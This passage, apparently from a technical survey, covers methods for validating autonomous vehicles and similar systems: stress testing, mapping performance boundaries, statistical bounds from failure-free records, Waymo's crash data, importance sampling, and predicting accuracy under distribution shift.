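Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for cases where only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting situations for each type of case and found 28 paths where only ACAS X failed and 39 where only TCAS did. Such comparisons are useful for software updates because a new version that is safer on average can still fail in situations the old one handled.

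*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) states that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. But this bound applies to each path separately, so thousands of less likely paths can still add up to a larger risk. It also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a search can settle on a failure that is only more likely than its neighbours.

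*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that no vehicle could avoid, and to find the same types repeatedly. Building knowledge of driving into the search produced a wider range of failures. This makes the results more useful, but it also makes them depend partly on which failures the engineers consider useful.

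### Mapping the edge of good performance

Engineers planning trials at sea need to know where the vehicle's behaviour changes, and finding a single likely failure isn't enough to show this. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a tool from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in the environment causes a large change in the outcome. In one example, moving an obstacle by a hundredth of a unit on the map determines whether the vehicle crashes, or avoids the obstacle but gives up on its waypoint.

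The tool first runs some scenarios and fits a fast approximate model to the results. It uses this model to choose further scenarios where results vary a lot between neighbours and where it has run few tests. After the simulations, it looks for pairs of neighbouring scenarios with different outcomes and returns them to the engineers. Field tests are expensive, so it makes sense to run them near the boundaries between these outcomes instead of where the vehicle is sure to pass or fail. According to *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a thesis on the algorithms behind the tool, naval test facilities have used it to identify conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour.

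Noise makes the boundaries harder to find. To study its effects, Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios by varying the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a no-go area, and ran each scenario ten times. The simulated vehicle could detect the obstacle by sonar, but it had to rely on a drifting estimate of its own position to avoid the no-go area. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely once, stayed safe but failed the mission once, and completed the mission but broke a safety rule once.

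As drift increased, the boundary widened from a line into a zone where either outcome was possible. On artificial functions with the same kind of noise, the adaptive search lost its advantage as this zone widened. When the zone covered almost the whole space, the search spread its tests evenly, as a much simpler method would.

Mullins and colleagues found more stable boundaries by replacing pass or fail with continuous quantities, such as the vehicle's distance from its waypoint. As drift increased, a program trained on the pass-or-fail boundaries eventually did no better than chance at separating the outcomes, but the error rate stayed constant when the program was trained on boundaries from the continuous quantities. Those boundaries marked where the vehicle made a different decision, such as when to turn back, even if drift made the result of that decision unpredictable.

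This helps engineers tell a navigation problem from a decision-making problem. But the boundaries stayed the same even when drift made the vehicle consistently miss its target, so a stable boundary isn't evidence that the vehicle performs well. Mullins and colleagues treat a sharp boundary as a sign of resilience because the outcome then depends less on luck, but a sharp boundary can also mean that performance collapses suddenly, which Woods calls brittleness. Engineers should therefore report both how sharp the boundary is and how much performance is lost there.

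### How much damage a system can tolerate

The same kind of search can map damage inside a system instead of conditions outside it. *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience* (Matei and Zhenirovskyy, April 2026) defines resilience capacity as the set of degradations under which a system still meets all its requirements. Each part has a degradation level between 0 (full function) and 1 (complete failure). With two parts, the possible combinations form a square, and the resilience capacity is a region of that square. The region's area measures resilience; with more parts, its volume does. An area of 0.3 means that the system tolerates 30% of all combinations, if every combination counts equally.

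Finding the edge of this region takes many tests, so Matei and Zhenirovskyy use active sampling. They train a program on a few tested combinations to estimate the probability p that the system tolerates a new one. They then test the combination whose outcome is most uncertain, as measured by the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Entropy is highest when p is 0.5, so the new tests fall close to the estimated edge. They retrain the program after each round.

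They also assume that less damage never makes performance worse. Under this assumption, a system that works with 40% damage to one part and 20% to another also works with 30% and 10%, so one test gives the results for many other combinations.

Their test case was a simulated factory with about 110 machines that make 40 types of part, and the requirement was to meet weekly demand. They compared the active method with a simpler one based on random sampling, using about 10,800 new combinations, half of them tolerable:

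| Tests used for training | Accuracy of random method | Accuracy of active method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,281 | 50% | 82% |
| 2,561 | 71% | 90% |

The methods make different kinds of error, which the accuracy figures don't show. The detailed results appear to swap two error measures, precision and recall, because the number of test points in each class differs between methods when it should be fixed. If so, the active method with 2,561 tests wrongly classed about 19% of the intolerable combinations as tolerable. The random method made no errors of this kind, because it calls a combination tolerable only if no part is more damaged than in a combination known to work. Its only mistakes were to class tolerable combinations as intolerable. An operator who mainly fears a breakdown might prefer it despite its lower accuracy.

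The tests were also lenient. To save computing time, Matei and Zhenirovskyy let machines divide their time between types of part in arbitrary fractions and checked only weekly averages. A factory may therefore pass this check without having a workable schedule, though any factory that fails it can't meet demand.

To forecast when a wearing system will leave the tolerable region, they fit an exponential curve to each machine's past degradation and extend it. For each future date, the trained program gives the probability c that the system still works. The probability that it first fails at date k is

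P(T = k) = E[c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ₋₁ × (1 − cₖ)]

where E is an average over the possible future curves. For a single curve with invented values of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6 for the next three weeks, the probability of first failing in week three is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 36%. In a simulation with wear on one group of machines, the forecasts were very uncertain early on and improved as data accumulated.

The formula underestimates survival when the uncertainty is about where the edge lies. Suppose wear stops at a point where the program gives a 0.9 probability that the system works. If the system works there this week, it will also work there next week. But the formula multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9 every week, which brings it down to 35% after ten weeks.

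In principle, the method could forecast when wear in an underwater vehicle's thrusters, battery and sonar will prevent it from finishing a survey. But the assumption that less damage is never worse may fail for an autonomous system. The vehicle may detect a complete sonar failure and surface, but it may act on slightly wrong sonar readings and hit the pipe.

### When someone chooses the disturbance

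An attacker can jam a vehicle's satellite positioning by drowning out the signal, or spoof it by sending a false one. Jamming is usually obvious because the vehicle loses its position, while spoofing leaves it with a plausible but wrong one. *Measuring robustness and resilience against counters on autonomous platforms* (Sierchio, Bookman and colleagues, 2021) points out that deceptive attacks are inherently harder to detect. It proposes measures that follow a system's performance over time, and applies them to target tracking, autonomous control and target recognition.

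An autonomous system can pass a test with random errors and still fail when an attacker introduces errors of the same size. Suppose a taxi's software rejects satellite positions that jump by more than half a metre from one second to the next. An attacker shifts the position to the left by 0.2 metres every second, so the software never rejects it. After a minute the position is 12 metres off, and the taxi could drive off the road. Random errors of the same size, equally likely to go left or right, would mostly cancel out and typically leave the position only about 1.5 metres off.

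An attacker who finds a rare weakness can use it every day, so how often a disturbance occurs naturally is a poor guide to the risk of an attack. When engineers use adaptive stress testing to study attacks, they should limit the search to what an attacker could do with the available equipment, access and knowledge, rather than use a reward that penalises unlikely disturbances.

Engineers should report the worst case they found and how much effort they spent finding it. For example, they might report that the largest position error was 9 metres in 5,000 simulated attacks by a program that knew the taxi's route and could shift its position by 0.2 metres a second. They should also report how the largest error grew during the search. If it had already reached 8.9 metres after 1,000 attacks, a longer search of the same kind would probably add little, but if it had reached only 4 metres by then,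 much worse attacks may remain.

Engineers can also hire a red team to attack the real system with a set goal, such as stealing a database. This avoids relying on a simulation, which includes only the threats its builders know about. But Ligo and colleagues caution that these exercises are expensive and usually happen only once, so they don't support statistical conclusions. They also caution that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill. Testers of live systems may also have to hold back to avoid disrupting critical functions. If a red team fails, the report should therefore include who was on the team, how long they had and which attacks were off limits.

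### Wrong simulators and empty searches

Most of these methods need thousands of runs, so engineers usually do them in simulation. A simulator can show failures that wouldn't happen in reality, or miss failures that would. Lee and colleagues' simulator had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. It also left out the early warnings that ACAS X gives pilots about nearby traffic. They concluded that some of the sudden manoeuvres in their results would be even rarer in reality than the simulator predicted. But noisy sensors or disobedient pilots could cause failures that the search could not find.

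Automated search can magnify the effect of simulator errors because it favours whatever produces a failure, including mistakes in the simulator. If a simulated tyre loses its grip too easily on wet roads, the search may return dozens of skids that no real car would suffer. Engineers can catch these false failures by repeating the scenarios on a test track. To find failures that the simulator misses, they also have to test some scenarios that the vehicle passes in simulation, preferably ones close to the boundary between passing and failing.

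Even with a perfect simulator, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that no failure exists. Lee and colleagues ran 100 two-aircraft searches. In the 82 that found no near-collision, they couldn't tell whether one was impossible from that starting situation or the search had missed it. A different search method may find failures that others miss. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found more likely failures with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, than with tree search. Koren and Kochenderfer's *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) then found failures in a pedestrian-crossing simulation that other reinforcement-learning methods couldn't find without hints such as the distance between car and pedestrian.

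One way to check a search is to plant known defects in the software and count how many it finds. If it finds only 12 of 20, finding nothing in the original software is weak evidence that there are no defects. Finding all 20 is more encouraging, although real defects may be harder to find than those an engineer thought of planting.

Formal verification can show that a failure is impossible, by mathematical proof or by checking every state a model can reach. Lee and colleagues note that this is difficult for large, complex systems, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of the system. The proof then applies to the simplified model, and engineers still have to show that the real vehicle behaves like it.

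## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search can show that a vehicle fails when three small errors coincide, but not how often that will happen. To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to count failures under conditions that match real use, or correct for the difference. When failures are rare, most of the evidence consists of runs without a failure.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an underwater vehicle fails to dock with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of n attempts in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, engineers need enough clean attempts that a vehicle exactly at the limit would get through them all only 5% of the time:

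(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. It therefore takes about 300 dockings without a failure to show that docking fails less than once in 100 attempts, and about 3,000 to show that it fails less than once in 1,000.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "confident" here means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand.

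Each failure during the test raises the total number of attempts the engineers need, to about 4.7/p after one failure, 6.3/p after two and 7.8/p after three. They can't discard a failure and restart the count unless they have changed the vehicle, because with enough restarts even a bad vehicle will eventually complete the test without a failure.

### How many miles for road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this bound to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

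Answering other questions takes far more driving. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If autonomous cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, having an 80% chance of demonstrating it takes 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so for injuries the earlier test takes 3.9 million miles, and these two take 125 million and 161 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling their cars.

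A larger improvement is easier to detect, but the formula for required mileage becomes unreliable when deaths are few because it uses a normal approximation. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this approximation as inaccurate for low crash numbers. If a fleet is 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives only 177 million miles. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 14% chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record with no deaths could not provide 95% confidence that a fleet is safer. An exact calculation puts the requirement at about 578 million miles, with no more than two deaths.

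### What the driverless record now shows

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Its cars covered about 50 million of those miles in the last three months alone. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same five areas, regardless of fault. These approximate counts follow from its published reductions:

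| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

For minor crashes, the best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention, so the researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

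These figures depend on that judgement. If the researchers had wrongly excluded another 32 crashes, the overall reduction would be 52%. Insurance claims partly avoid this problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims than for drivers in general and 86% fewer than for drivers of recent models. The insurer Swiss Re led that study in collaboration with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent. But both sources indicate that the cars have substantially fewer minor crashes. No good human benchmark exists for the slightest contacts.

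The evidence on injuries is stronger. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, although both analyses rely on crash reports that Waymo filed. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in serious injuries. Waymo's cars had three serious-injury crashes, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's expected number is 7.8, so the human estimate would have to be about seven times too high for the advantage to disappear. Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15% of the time.

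Nobody can yet say the same about deaths. Waymo itself says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its cars have also been involved in fatal crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025, was thrown into the path of another car and died. Even if that were the only death, the distance needed would rise from 275 million miles to 435 million. At the national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths in 271 million miles, but they would have one or none about a fifth of the time. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death in August 2026 in Dallas, outside the five areas, after a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

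Other drivers played a large part in both deaths and in most of the fleet's serious crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag and found that another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Waymo's figures fit this pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at intersections but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions.

All of this concerns one company. Other American operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so analysts can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes those operators by comparing the mix of crash types. This method doesn't need mileage data, but it can't show how often a company's vehicles crash.

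### When testing cannot reach the target

Some requirements are so strict that no feasible amount of testing could confirm them. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993. A common target for aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under the 3/p bound, confirming this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even a thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years, and the design would be obsolete long before then.

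The same limit applies when engineers use a failure-free record to predict how long a system will keep running. Suppose they start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 99.9% chance of surviving one more. To be nearly sure that a system will survive a given period, engineers need a failure-free record much longer than that period, or some other reason for confidence.

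In Bayesian inference, engineers state how plausible they consider each failure rate before a test (the prior), then update it with the results (the posterior). When the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and engineers rarely have grounds for specifying a complete one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini et al., 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as "we are 80% confident that the design goal has been met". Of all the priors consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

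In an invented example, engineers want to claim that docking fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. From simulations and earlier vehicles, they are 80% confident that the rate is no higher than the design goal of one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts that 80% exactly at one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000. The vehicle then docks 2,000 times without a failure. The probability of such a record is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.82, if the vehicle meets the goal, and 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135, if it misses the claim. The posterior confidence is

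(0.8 × 0.82) / (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.135) ≈ 0.96

The engineers would have reached 95% confidence after about 1,730 dockings, compared with 3,000 under the earlier bound. The two kinds of confidence have different meanings, so these figures compare only the amount of testing. If the engineers had been only 50% confident at the start, they would have needed about 3,270 dockings, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing needed.

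A single failure can sharply reduce the confidence this method gives. Suppose one of the 2,000 dockings fails, and the engineers accept that no vehicle could have a failure rate below one in a million. The least favourable prior now puts the 80% at one in a million. A vehicle that good would almost never fail in 2,000 attempts, so the failure is strong evidence that the vehicle is a bad one, and confidence drops from 96% to about 3%. Getting back to 95% takes about 8,500 dockings in total with only that one failure, compared with 4,700 for the standard method. Allowing that the vehicle may be nearly perfect therefore makes the result more pessimistic, even though the assumption looks generous. Zhao and colleagues warn that naive attempts to be conservative can go wrong for reasons like this.

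A company also needs a basis for its prior confidence. If its 80% is a guess, the calculated answer will be no more reliable than that guess, however precise it looks. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be sound. They also point out that a car's learned software may be hard to verify, but a simpler subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop may be easier to verify.

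### Testing dangerous conditions more often

Simulation can supply far more trials than field testing, but plain simulation also needs a great many runs to estimate how often rare failures occur. If each of n runs fails with probability p, the standard error of the estimate is about √(p/n), or 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. Reducing the standard error to 10% of p requires np = 100, which means about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes 100 million runs.

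Importance sampling reduces this number. Engineers run dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each result less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in real use and q(x) its probability in the tests. Each result gets the weight p(x)/q(x). A condition that is 50 times too common in the tests counts for a fiftieth as much, so the weighted average comes out right. (The same weights can, within limits, carry results over to a new place.)

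Suppose storms occur on one trip in 10,000, and a taxi fails in 1% of storms and never otherwise. Its overall failure probability is one in a million. Engineers simulate storms in half of their runs, so they weight each storm result by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, they simulate 10,000 storms and see about 100 failures. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

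The engineers succeeded because they knew where the danger was. Suppose the taxi also fails on one clear-weather trip in a million, for a reason nobody suspects. The true failure probability is then two in a million, but the 10,000 clear-weather runs will almost certainly contain no failure, and the engineers will report half the true figure with the same small margin of error. In the 1% of cases where a clear-weather failure occurs, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. A few results with very large weights are therefore a sign that the tests neglected something important, but tests can also do so without producing any such results.

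Choosing q is hard when there are many vehicles and pedestrians. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a car to create dangerous situations, using only safety-critical moments for training. They then weighted the results to recover the natural crash rate. They reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

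*TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator and uses it to test Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. About 6,000 simulated episodes gave a rate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times the human rate. A rate this high is comparatively easy to estimate, because 100 crashes would occur in about 24,000 miles. Estimating the human rate with the same precision would take about 54 million miles. The simulator gave the program perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights, so the measured rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

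In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that others have applied importance sampling to complete driving systems, but that this typically requires a validated simulator or other detailed inputs. Importance weights correct for how often a condition occurs in simulation, but not for errors in how it is simulated, such as a storm that is milder than a real one.

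### Trials that are not independent

Every calculation so far has treated the trials as independent. Suppose taxis complete 3,000 trips in wet weather without a failure, 30 in each of 100 storms. If all the trips in a storm would fail or none would, the fleet has effectively completed 100 trials instead of 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure probability is 3% instead of 0.1%. The effective number of trials is usually somewhere between the two. To estimate it roughly, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. A correlation of only 0.1 makes these 3,000 trips equivalent to about 770 independent trials.

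*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to dependent tests and finds that, counterintuitively, seeing some failures can allow confidence to grow towards certainty. A likely reason is that a few scattered failures show that the tests weren't all alike, whereas an unbroken run of successes might only show that they were.

The record also has to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either lets a car's plan go ahead or intervenes. In their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. A coarser log would record only "four failures", and they show that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. The finer log takes more work to compile. A safe outcome after the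 monitor brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

### When the software changes

A software update can remove old failures and introduce new ones, so strictly speaking, the count of failures should restart with each update. Waymo pools data from all its software releases, and says that research on other safety technologies commonly does the same. Pooling is a fair way to measure the fleet's past effect on safety, but the average includes versions no longer in use.

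Suppose Waymo replaced its software every six weeks. At its pace in spring 2026, each release would drive about 24 million miles. If a release had no serious-injury crashes in that distance, the 3/p bound would put its rate below 0.125 per million miles, which is better than the human benchmark of 0.21. If it had no deaths, the bound would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, over eleven times the human rate, so data from one release alone couldn't show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

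Engineers can keep some of the earlier evidence if they can justify a link between the versions. If they are 95% confident that the old version met its limit and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85% confident that the new one meets it too, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%. Engineers need separate evidence for the 90% figure, for example from running both versions through the same simulated scenarios. Zhao and colleagues discuss such links more fully, for new software and for new environments. They also suggest that the rate could be treated as roughly constant because a separate safety subsystem may prevent most accidents even as the learned software changes. But they oppose basing safety claims on a falling trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over.

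### When the conditions change

A failure record also reflects a particular operational profile, the mix of conditions in which the system operated. Suppose a fleet completes three million trips without a failure, 300 of them involving floodwater. The overall failure probability is below one in a million with 95% confidence. But the record contains only 300 trials in floodwater, so it can't rule out a 1% failure probability on those trips. If floods become ten times as common, a 1% failure probability in floodwater would by itself produce an average of ten failures per million trips, ten times the limit the fleet had apparently demonstrated. If an attacker chooses the condition, its past frequency hardly matters.

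Engineers can't always tell from total mileage how often a system will fail in new conditions. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in places with little snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about freeways or blizzards. The mix of trips is also changing as the fleet grows. More than 100 million of those miles were driven in the first half of 2026.

### Ordinary miles and city-wide disruptions

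Crash rates are a particularly poor guide to recovery from a citywide disruption, partly because they measure the wrong outcome. A taxi that blocks a fire engine for an hour may add nothing to the crash count. Even a stop that leads to a crash may not be counted. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes without contact, to match police data on those drivers. It also excludes freeway crashes.

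Large disruptions also provide very few trials. If a blackout stops hundreds of taxis that depend on the same network and remote staff, their recovery is closer to one trial than to hundreds. Suppose a fleet has recovered acceptably from all four of the city-wide disruptions it has faced. The 3/p shortcut doesn't work with so few trials, but solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.53, so the record can't rule out, at 95% confidence, failure in half of all such events. Another hundred million ordinary miles wouldn't change that figure, because they would include no city-wide disruptions.

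Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles. In early April, according to Understanding AI, its service in Wuhan appeared to shut down suddenly, and cars stopped across the city, including on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. The Chinese government doesn't release crash data, but even a complete record of those miles could have contained almost no information about how likely such a shutdown was or how quickly the service would recover from one.

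## Predicting performance in conditions not yet tried

A record of past trips can help engineers predict performance in a new place if they know how performance varied with conditions. If the new place has a different mix of familiar conditions, they can adjust the record with simple arithmetic. For a condition the system has never encountered, they need either a trial or an assumption that links it to familiar conditions.

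### Reweighting the record

Suppose a driverless taxi completes 99% of its trips in dry weather, 95% in rain and 70% in snow. (All the figures for this taxi are invented.) In its home city, 90% of trips are dry, 9% are rainy and 1% are snowy, so its overall success rate is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.9835

The company wants to expand to a city where the mix is 60% dry, 20% rainy and 20% snowy. There the rate would be

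0.60 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.924

The same taxi would fail on 7.6% of trips instead of 1.65%, or 4.6 times as often. Importance sampling uses the same principle.

The new estimate is less precise than the old one. If the home record covers 10,000 trips, only 100 of them were in snow, so the 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. This hardly affects the overall rate at home, which is accurate to about a quarter of a point. In the new city, snow is twenty times as common, and the margin for the overall rate grows to about 1.8 points. The engineers would do better to run more trips in snow, because another 10,000 trips at home would add only 100 snowy ones.

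Reweighting also assumes that the success rate within each condition stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how methods for estimating performance commonly assume that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't. This assumption can be false when a condition is defined broadly. Suppose four-fifths of the snowy trips at home were in light snow, with 80% success, and the rest were in heavy snow, with 30%, making the success rate in snow 70%. If half the snowy trips in the new city are in heavy snow, success in snow falls to 55% and the overall rate to 89.4%.

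Splitting snow into light and heavy would correct this error but leave only about 20 trips for estimating success in heavy snow. The data can also get worse while the mix changes, for example if road salt clouds the taxi's cameras, and no split by weather would account for the salt. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* deals with such combined changes, which most earlier work left out.

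### A condition missing from the record

Now suppose that 5% of trips in the new city are in freezing fog, which the taxi has never driven in, and the other 95% follow the 60/20/20 mix. Those other trips contribute 0.95 × 0.924, or 87.8 percentage points, to the overall success rate. If the taxi fails on every foggy trip, the overall rate is 87.8%. If it completes them all, the rate is 92.8%. Data from more trips in dry weather, rain and snow would make both ends of this range more precise, but the range would stay five points wide because 5% of trips are in fog.

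The gap may not affect whether the taxi passes. However it performs in fog, the taxi passes if the company requires 85% success and fails if the company requires 95%. If the company requires 90%, the taxi passes only if it completes at least 44% of its foggy trips.

An engineer could raise the bottom of the range to 91.3% by assuming that fog is no worse than snow, which is plausible but unsupported by the record. Thirty foggy trips without a failure would be much better evidence. They would put the success rate in fog above 90% with 95% confidence, and the overall rate between 92.3% and 92.8%. The company should spread the trips over many foggy days so that they count as separate trials.

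### Predicting accuracy without labels

The company may not be able to wait for thirty foggy days, or may not want to send out a car that could crash. Pictures are easier to get. A person can drive a car with cameras through the new city and bring back a million of them in a few weeks. But to measure how accurately the taxi's software recognises objects, the company also needs labels, which are the right answers for each picture, and people have to supply them.

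Researchers have looked for ways to predict a system's accuracy after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested the system and those in which it now operates. Their methods use labelled images from the old conditions and usually only unlabelled images from the new ones.

The starting point was *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which tested more than 3,000 trained models, mostly image-recognition programs, in old and new conditions. The researchers converted each accuracy with the probit function, which expresses a percentage as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and plotted the new results against the old. The points then fell almost on a straight line. For 790 models tested on small photographs with artificial fog, the fit (R²) was 0.990, where 1 is a perfect line. For 162 models tested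 on satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. Older statistical methods fell on the same lines as neural networks.

Accuracy usually dropped in the new conditions, but the line gave the size of the drop. For the foggy photographs, a later study measured a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228. A model with 95% accuracy on clear photographs has a probit value of 1.645, and

0.834 × 1.645 − 0.228 = 1.144

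which converts back to an accuracy of 87.4%.

To use this, engineers have to assume that their model lies on the same line as the others, and they need some labels from the new conditions to draw the line. Miller and colleagues also found shifts without a clear line. In one collection of tissue samples, the models had to detect tumours in images from a hospital they hadn't seen in training. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on the new one.

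In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) predicted accuracy in new conditions without new labels. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, right or wrong, which requires no labels. They compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 collections of test data. Wherever accuracy in old and new conditions fell on a line, agreement also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For the foggy photographs, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. It predicts 88.3% accuracy for the model with 95% accuracy in the old conditions, about one point more than the accuracy line predicts. Where the pattern held, their method's average error was at most two percentage points.

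This prediction assumes that the two lines match. Baek and colleagues called the match unintuitive and found it only for neural networks. It did not hold on the tissue samples or on wildlife photographs from new camera sites. On the tissue samples, though, agreement was as scattered as accuracy, so an engineer without labels would still have seen that the prediction was unreliable. The networks may also share a mistake, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If every network mistakes floodwater for wet asphalt, they will agree even though they are all wrong.

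A third approach uses the model's confidence, the score it attaches to each answer. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) set a threshold on this score using labelled data from the old conditions. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 old images. The engineers choose the threshold so that 950 of the 1,000 images score above it. If 880 of 1,000 new images score above the same threshold, the engineers predict 88% accuracy in the new conditions. In the original experiments, these predictions were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method assumes that confidence falls along with accuracy, so it will overestimate the accuracy of a model that is confidently wrong in fog.

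### Where these predictions have failed since

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that models with better scores in old conditions can do worse in new ones, which is a worse problem than a scattered plot. The researchers trained models on images with some wrong labels and a misleading clue, such as a colour weakly linked to the digit shown. When few labels were wrong, models that did better in the old conditions also did better in the new ones, but when many were wrong, the models with the best old scores did worst in the new conditions. The same happened with satellite images, but not when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted every wrong label. Wrong labels are common in large collections of road images, so a company that chose its software by the home-city score could pick the worst candidate for the new city.

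Newer estimators also have weaknesses. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two methods, AC and POT, as the mix of a radar detector's answers shifts. AC was more sensitive to the shift. Most of POT's errors stayed below 0.1, but an error of 0.1 is large for a detector that is wrong 5% of the time. POT uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference, so it could presumably become less accurate if the true mix of objects changed.

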